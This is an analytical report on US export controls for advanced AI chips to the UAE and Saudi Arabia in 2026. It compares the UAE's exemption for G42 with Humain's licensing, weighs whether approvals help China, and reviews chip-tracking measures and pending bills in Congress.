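Effective 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners. Ata (2026) reported in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE was the first Arab country to get this status.

Advanced AI chips do not normally need a licence to go to a country in A:5. BIS made an exception for the UAE by keeping the licence requirement and exempting particular recipients, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out:

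| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
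| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |

The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. BIS's separate controls on how buyers use the chips still apply, and since November these have included the rule on remote access. G42 therefore still needs a licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than that rule allows.

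G42 and Core42 can keep their exemption after 6 April 2027 if they become US companies or if BIS approves them again. BIS has not defined "US companies". June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that qualifying could mean moving their headquarters, coming under a US parent or changing their shareholders. The National Law Review notes that BIS has also not explained what applicants for approval must include, although it will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record".

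The arrangement continued under the November 2026 rule. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE but keeps an exception for preapproved recipients, according to Holland & Knight.

### What Saudi Arabia has instead

BIS does not appear to have given Saudi Arabia anything equivalent by early December 2026. The kingdom is still in Country Group D:4, and Humain has no exemption like G42's. Park said Saudi Arabia has a licence that the US can revoke for a specific product or user and that "may be ephemeral".

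The main practical difference is that Nvidia needs a licence covering any chips it sends to Humain, while G42 can order chips without waiting for BIS approval, at least until April. But Washington can change the UAE's status too.

There is no public record of Saudi Arabia asking for the same treatment. Much of its AI agreement with the US is secret, so it may have asked privately. The closest thing to a sign of interest is Mohammed Soliman's view that Humain wanted outside investors partly with an arrangement like G42's in mind. If Saudi Arabia never asked, its absence from the July rule was not a refusal.

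### Which differences could explain it?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia differ in several ways that might matter to US officials:

| Difference | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Did BIS cite it in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break with Chinese technology | G42 dropped Chinese hardware suppliers and said it had sold its Chinese holdings | Humain promised not to buy Huawei equipment | No |
| Defence status | Major Defense Partner | Major Non-NATO Ally | Yes |
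| 2026 war with Iran | Dozens of strikes coordinated with the US and Israel, according to press reports | Reportedly made its own strikes but refused joint action | Yes, as the UAE's "key role" |
| Controls against diversion | National export control system and a resident BIS officer | Details of Humain's safeguards are secret | Yes |
| Investment in the US | More than $1 trillion, by BIS's figure, and a promise to match AI spending | A pledge of almost $1 trillion | Yes |
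| Missile controls | Out of Country Group D:4 | Still in D:4 | No comment on Saudi Arabia |

#### Defence ties and the war

The military explanation has the most direct support. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was upgrading the UAE "in recognition of" its status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The only other Major Defense Partner is India, which BIS moved to A:5 in 2018. However, India had also joined international groups that coordinate export controls, while the UAE's only listing in Group A is A:5.

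The two Gulf states also responded differently to the war with Iran. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes alongside the US and Israel, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in i24NEWS's *UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran*. The Saudi crown prince refused to join coordinated military action, according to Gulf officials cited in To Vima. In April Saudi Arabia complained to Washington that the Emirati strikes raised the risk of Iranian retaliation across the region, The Jerusalem Post reported.

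Saudi Arabia took some part in the fighting. Its air force struck Iran in late March after Iranian attacks on the kingdom, according to Reuters reporting cited in Air Data News' *Reports suggest Gulf states carried out direct strikes on Iran*. BIS has not said what the UAE's "key role" was, so it may have meant something other than airstrikes.

The war explains the UAE's move to A:5 better than it explains the chip exemption. BIS's press release presents the exemption separately, as a result of the AI framework the US and the UAE signed in May 2025, well before the war. Saudi Arabia signed its own AI agreement six months later. Park suggested that part of the reason might simply be that Riyadh is further behind in the process, though she said to treat this "with a grain of salt" because the differences in defence ties and compliance would remain.

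#### Diversion

BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods. BIS keeps an export control officer there who works with local authorities to stop smuggling networks. Park said it was unclear whether Humain had a similar arrangement, so the Emirati system "may seem more legible to Washington".

The UAE's record is mixed, however. Biden officials accused it of letting Russia get around sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine. BIS noted the risk that procurement networks would exploit the country's new status, and it kept the licence requirement for most Emirati companies. BIS seems to trust a few named buyers much more than the country as a whole. If so, Saudi Arabia might need to win approval for Humain more than it needs to reform its entire export system.

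#### Investment and the Trump family's business

Both countries put their total investment at about $1 trillion, so the totals do not clearly distinguish them. However, the UAE's AI framework commits it to matching its data centre spending with investment in US AI infrastructure, and BIS said the UAE had reaffirmed this commitment. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. It is not known whether the Saudi agreement requires matching investment.

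Democrats have suggested another financial explanation. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, for about $500 million. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* lists ten later policy steps that helped the UAE, including G42's chip approval, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The deal created a serious conflict of interest, but the list doesn't show that the payment caused the decisions. It also ends in February 2026, before the rule that gave the UAE its advantage.

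#### Missiles

Saudi Arabia's place in D:4 also raises the question of Chinese help with its missiles. *Saudi Arabia Said to Produce Ballistic Missiles* (Masterson, 2022) describes a US intelligence assessment that the kingdom was making ballistic missiles with Chinese help. An analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies later identified what appears to be an underground missile base in central Saudi Arabia, mostly complete by early 2024, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia may be expanding ballistic missile force, satellite images show*. In October 2026, EnterpriseAM's *Humain finds its anchor* reported satellite images that suggested work towards longer-range missiles, "possibly with Chinese help".

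When the UAE left D:4, BIS lifted restrictions on supplying and supporting certain missile and drone projects there. US officials may not want to do the same for Saudi Arabia, which appears to build missiles with China. That would be a good reason to keep Saudi Arabia in D:4, but BIS could still exempt chips alone without changing the country's group. The UAE's exemption depends on a list of approved recipients, and BIS could write a similar list for Saudi Arabia. No official has publicly given missiles as the reason BIS hasn't done so.

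#### G42's break

G42 would probably have had much more trouble getting onto the list if its data centres still ran on Huawei servers. This is an inference from the Biden administration's demands and from the Trump administration's refusal to allow Huawei hardware beside US chips in Saudi Arabia. Neither BIS's rule nor *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026), which welcomes the rule, mentions G42's break with Huawei. Park also found "no formal public statement" that Washington favours one country over the other because of China.

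The break applied to only one company. The UAE's sovereign funds Adia and Mubadala still invest in China, according to Park. Saudi Arabia's PIF and Aramco also invest there, and the Emirati funds' investments did not stop BIS from upgrading the UAE. Humain's Arabic model from MiniMax cannot explain why BIS treated the two countries differently either, because Humain launched it two months after the rule.

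### The equal approvals of November 2025

In November 2025, the US allowed G42 and Humain to buy the same number of chips. By then, G42 had spent two years distancing itself from China, while Humain's main public concession was its promise about Huawei. If officials had allocated chips according to how much each company gave up, G42 should have received more.

The equal numbers may have other explanations. Humain was a new company with no large stock of Huawei servers or shares in Chinese companies to give up. Officials may have chosen the same figure to avoid favouring one Gulf rival over the other. The secret conditions attached to the chips may also have differed.

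The two companies received equal approvals, but their countries may not have. A month earlier, the US had reportedly approved billions of dollars of chips for the UAE, with none for G42. Under the May 2025 plan, the UAE could import up to 500,000 chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to projects run by American companies. Some US officials wanted to cut off G42's direct access, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Middle East Eye. They apparently trusted American operators in the UAE more than they trusted G42's promises, even after its break with China.

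### What two countries can show

Saudi Arabia kept extensive business with China and still got US chips for its AI company, Humain. G42's break with China did not quickly win it better treatment than Humain. But the two countries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of that break. Nobody can know what BIS would have done in July 2026 if G42 had kept its Chinese suppliers, or if Saudi Arabia had fought beside the US and also sold its stake in Zhipu.

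BIS's next decision on G42 and Core42 may show more clearly whether Washington cares about a chip buyer's investments in China as well as its hardware. If the two companies apply to stay on the list after 6 April 2027, the Commerce Secretary will have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Those officials could ask what became of the Chinese holdings that Lunate took over. If they approved the companies only on condition that those holdings were sold, that would be much better evidence that Washington cares about such investments.

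## Does approving chips for Saudi Arabia weaken China or help it?

Approving chips for Saudi Arabia probably takes little business from Huawei at present, because Huawei cannot make enough AI chips even for its Chinese customers. Whether approval helps China depends mainly on who uses the chips in Saudi data centres.

Supporters of approval fear that Huawei will win a foreign market, while opponents fear that Chinese developers and the Chinese military will gain computing power. If Saudi Arabia bought its chips from Huawei, Huawei would earn more, but Chinese developers would have fewer chips.

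### The case for approval

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser during the 2025 talks, argued that refusal would push the Gulf states towards Huawei. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute memo on the approvals, adds that they keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack". Together, their case has four premises:

1. If Washington refused, the kingdom would buy from Huawei.
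2. Huawei could supply enough good chips.
3. US chips tie the kingdom to US software and rules.
4. Licence conditions give Washington continuing influence.

Refusing to license the chips would give Huawei the Saudi market only if the first two claims are both true. The last two could justify approval even if Huawei had no chips to sell.

#### Would the kingdom turn to Huawei?

Huawei had offered the Saudis AI chips by mid-2025, so buying from Huawei was a real possibility. But Humain then waited six months for its US licence, and no Saudi company is publicly known to have bought Huawei's Ascend AI chips during that time or since. This is only modest evidence against Sacks's view, because Humain had good reason to expect approval. Humain's promise not to buy from Huawei is even weaker evidence, because Humain made it to win the licence.

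Turning to other American suppliers would not have helped Humain, because AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same US approvals, as EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) points out. Humain could still have rented computing power abroad, put more of its own chips in US data centres, or applied again with stronger safeguards. Sacks's argument works best against a permanent refusal, but some of his colleagues only wanted binding safeguards before approval.

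#### Could Huawei supply the chips?

Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May that this would fall short of demand, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placing orders. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC manufactures the chips and gets far fewer working ones from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

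The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The group thinks the main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Huawei, forecasting in 2025 that SMIC's capacity would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of that year. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, since Huawei might have plenty of processors but too little memory for them.

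In a 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that White House officials reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. He disputed their view of Huawei, arguing that its recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

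The same officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which links 384 Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Nvidia chips. Even on this comparison, which favours Huawei, it needed more than five chips to match one of Nvidia's. At that ratio, replacing the 35,000 chips that the US approved for Humain would take about 187,000 Ascends, a quarter of Huawei's 2026 target for the 950PR. Replacing the 400,000 that Humain wants by 2030 would take more than two million. These figures are rough because both companies have since released newer chips.

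A system with five times as many processors also tends to use more electricity and is harder to keep running. Cheap Saudi energy would make the extra electricity use less of a problem.

It is unclear how many AI chips Huawei exports. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had shipped more than 1,000 AI systems, each combining hundreds of chips, to over 370 customers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, a Greek account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Huawei did not say how many of those customers were outside China, and it acknowledged having limited production capacity.

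For now, almost any Ascend chip sent to Riyadh would be one that a Chinese company wanted. Beijing might accept this in return for a prestigious foreign customer. But Huawei plans two more AI chips for 2027, and Sacks's argument will be more convincing if Huawei's output grows faster than Chinese demand.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, said Chinese chips were "a couple of generations behind" the best, partly because the US restricts China's access to chipmaking machines, according to a summary by his law firm, Covington. If he is right, Washington can limit Huawei's exports more by restricting those machines than by winning over Huawei's potential customers one at a time.

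#### Do US chips bring US software and rules?

Approving chips for Saudi Arabia weakens China in some ways and helps it in others. Much of the software in Gulf data centres comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, EnterpriseAM reports, and programmers who have written code for Nvidia's CUDA software need time and money to move it to Huawei's Ascend chips. US export rules also still apply to the chips after delivery.

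But Nvidia chips can run Chinese models as easily as American ones, so Saudi companies can buy American hardware and still choose Chinese software. Humain's Arabic model from MiniMax is an example.

That choice could eventually affect which chips Saudi companies buy, too. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. V4 still works with software made for Nvidia's chips. If later Chinese models ran much better on Ascend, Saudi companies that had built services on those models would have a reason to buy from Huawei.

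#### How long does the influence last?

Washington's influence comes mostly from chips that Saudi Arabia has not yet received. If Humain already had 300,000 of the 400,000 chips it wants, it would be hurt much less if Washington refused the rest.

Some of that influence would return as the chips aged. The Middle East Institute notes that advanced chips are at peak performance only briefly before the next generation arrives. A company that wants to compete for AI customers has to keep buying new chips, so Washington could punish a breach by withholding them.

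Withholding chips would also hurt American companies. Nvidia would lose sales, and xAI might not get its planned Saudi computing power on time. US officials could therefore hesitate to stop shipments over anything but a serious breach.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China get Nvidia chips, somewhat supports this worry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after the case became a national scandal.

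### The case against approval

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi and the Democratic senators who opposed the Gulf deals feared that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. Their case has since grown stronger because Saudi companies have kept their Chinese partners, BIS has few people to check on the chips, and the public does not know what Humain agreed to.

#### The Chinese partners

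Saudi Arabia kept using Chinese technology after the approval. In September 2026, *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) described Chinese AI companies, robotaxis and factories as arriving in the kingdom or already there. The same month, Humain launched its MiniMax model and Mobily announced its cloud deal with ByteDance.

Saudi Arabia was never likely to cut all ties with China, its largest oil customer, but it doesn't need to do so to keep China from getting or using the chips. A Chinese robotaxi company in Riyadh gets no computing power from Humain unless Humain rents it some. The critics' evidence is much stronger where a Chinese company works directly with the chip buyer, as MiniMax does, than where it refines oil with Aramco.

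#### Diversion and the shortage of inspectors

Criminals have reportedly diverted US chips on a large scale, and not only through countries with close ties to China. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A buyer's investments in China are therefore a poor predictor of whether its chips will be diverted.

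BIS had only 25 enforcement officials abroad in July 2026. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in November that BIS "has failed to enforce the rules", according to Freedom Bunker.

Humain's chips are easier to check than most. A GB300 rack holds 72 processors, so 35,000 of them would fill about 490 racks, or twice that if the Commerce Department counted each pair of processors as one chip. A small team could count them all and compare serial numbers in a few days. Each rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so it is much harder to load onto a lorry and resell than an ordinary server with eight processors.

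This argument addresses the fear of diversion well, and Sacks made a version of it in 2025. It does not address remote access, which inspectors could detect only from Humain's customer records.

#### Secret conditions

Humain has to obey its licence conditions whether or not the public can read them. But keeping the conditions secret makes it harder for outsiders to help BIS detect breaches. For example, an American supplier that saw MiniMax engineers logging in to Humain's servers might not know whether this was a breach.

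### The US has approved chips for China itself

The US government spent much of 2026 approving advanced chips for Chinese companies. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs to Chinese companies, according to licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million. The approved total included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reported. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

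These approvals were much larger than Humain's. If all 879,868 chips were H200s, they would have about seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of 35,000 B300s, the processors in the GB300. Tencent's share alone would exceed Humain's. If Humain's allowance was 35,000 pairs of B300s, the overall ratio would be nearly four to one.

#### Few of the chips arrived

Approval does not mean that a Chinese company received the chips. Suppliers had delivered none by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments", the South China Morning Post reported. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

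Part of the reason was that Chinese companies had paused their purchases because Beijing wanted them to use domestic chips, as the financial news site Barchart reported in May. This complicates the case for policing Saudi data centres, since Beijing seems willing to give up some computing power now to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. However, Beijing might object less to a company renting better chips abroad than to one filling its own data centres with H200s.

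The approvals also drew strong criticism. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called such sales "a big mistake" in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Estevez also objected, but argued that US companies had plenty of non-Chinese markets for their chips. Someone who agrees with him could oppose selling to Tencent but support selling to Humain.

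#### What is still withheld

The January rule covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, only just qualifies. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, is well above the limit, and so is Vera Rubin, the generation Nvidia is now selling.

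| Chip | TPP | Can BIS consider it case by case for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300, which Humain uses | About 54,000 | No |

There is still a good case for controlling who uses Humain's chips, because the US continues to deny chips of this kind to China. EnterpriseAM reported in October that no rival could yet match Blackwell for training AI models. A Chinese developer that rented B300s in Riyadh would be using chips it could not lawfully buy at home.

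Washington now has a weaker case for objecting to Saudi investments in Chinese technology companies, because it has approved 150,000 chips for Tencent. According to Barchart, it also approved Lenovo to distribute H200s in China, which makes it even harder to treat Alat's $2 billion of Lenovo bonds as a serious security problem. This reasoning doesn't apply to Zhipu, which remains on the Entity List.

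### Conditions that could reduce the risk

#### Publishing the requirements

The Middle East Institute urges Washington to publish the requirements for Humain and G42. Suppliers and employees could then recognise a breach. BIS could publish the main prohibitions while keeping guard rotas and network plans secret. The institute also wants a standard time between approval and delivery.

A fixed delivery timetable would mainly help the buyer, because chips lose value during paperwork delays. It could also weaken Washington's influence if officials felt they had to release chips on schedule despite unresolved questions about a customer. BIS could avoid this by making each delivery depend on a satisfactory inspection of the last one.

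#### Checking where the chips are

According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Humain seems to fit that description, although Nvidia has not published a list. The software lets Nvidia verify a chip's identity and location during a BIS inspection.

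Such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Riyadh from Shenzhen, but not to detect whether someone has moved a server from Humain's data centre to Huawei's across the city. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, which would help detect moves within the city. It has not said when the software requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties.

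#### Limiting Chinese customers and suppliers

A limit on customers would do the most to curb remote access, which location checks cannot detect. Humain's licence could set the limit at zero, well below the threshold in the November 2026 general rule. To work, the limit would have to cover resellers, subsidiaries and contractors, and BIS would need access to usage logs.

A limit on suppliers would deal with leakage. It could ban Huawei network equipment and Dahua cameras from any site with licensed chips and require checks on maintenance staff. There is less reason to ban Chinese open-weight models, since their developers get no computing power when Humain runs them. Banning the models would also push Humain to run them on other hardware, possibly Huawei's.

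Washington could also ask PIF or Aramco to sell particular Chinese holdings, but that would use up some of its influence and do little to protect the chips.

### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon turn some of these ideas into law. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites people familiar with the talks who say House and Senate leaders have agreed to add the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The same people say the last committee chairman whose consent was needed gave it on 3 December. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

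| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location or inventory checks on exported AI chips | House committee approved it in March; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit remote access by Chinese companies | House committee approved it in January; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
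| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled chips | House passed it in January; no known Senate vote |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report illegal chip exports | Senate passed it in May |

The Chip Security Act would affect Humain most directly, because its new chips would need a tracking mechanism before they left for Saudi Arabia. The bill would do less about chips already there. The House committee approved it 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to implement the main requirement, according to Legis1. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

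Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent ban. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the original bill also gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences for China. It is unclear whether that provision remains.

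The bill is aimed at China, but its wording could also affect Gulf countries. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a related amendment by Brian Mast that defined an "allied country" as one in Country Group A on 1 January 2026. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE was in that group then. If negotiators kept the definition, any easier terms for allies would exclude both countries, even though BIS moved the UAE into Group A in July.

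The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the doubt about BIS's power to control rented chips. The House passed it 369–22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. Eastland does not list it among the bills for the defence package, though the AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access might have some of the same effects.

Rewards for whistleblowers could partly make up for the shortage of inspectors. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Mark Warner's office, describes a programme at BIS that would pay for reports of illegal exports. A technician at a Saudi data centre may notice a missing rack or a customer hiding its identity long before an American official visits.
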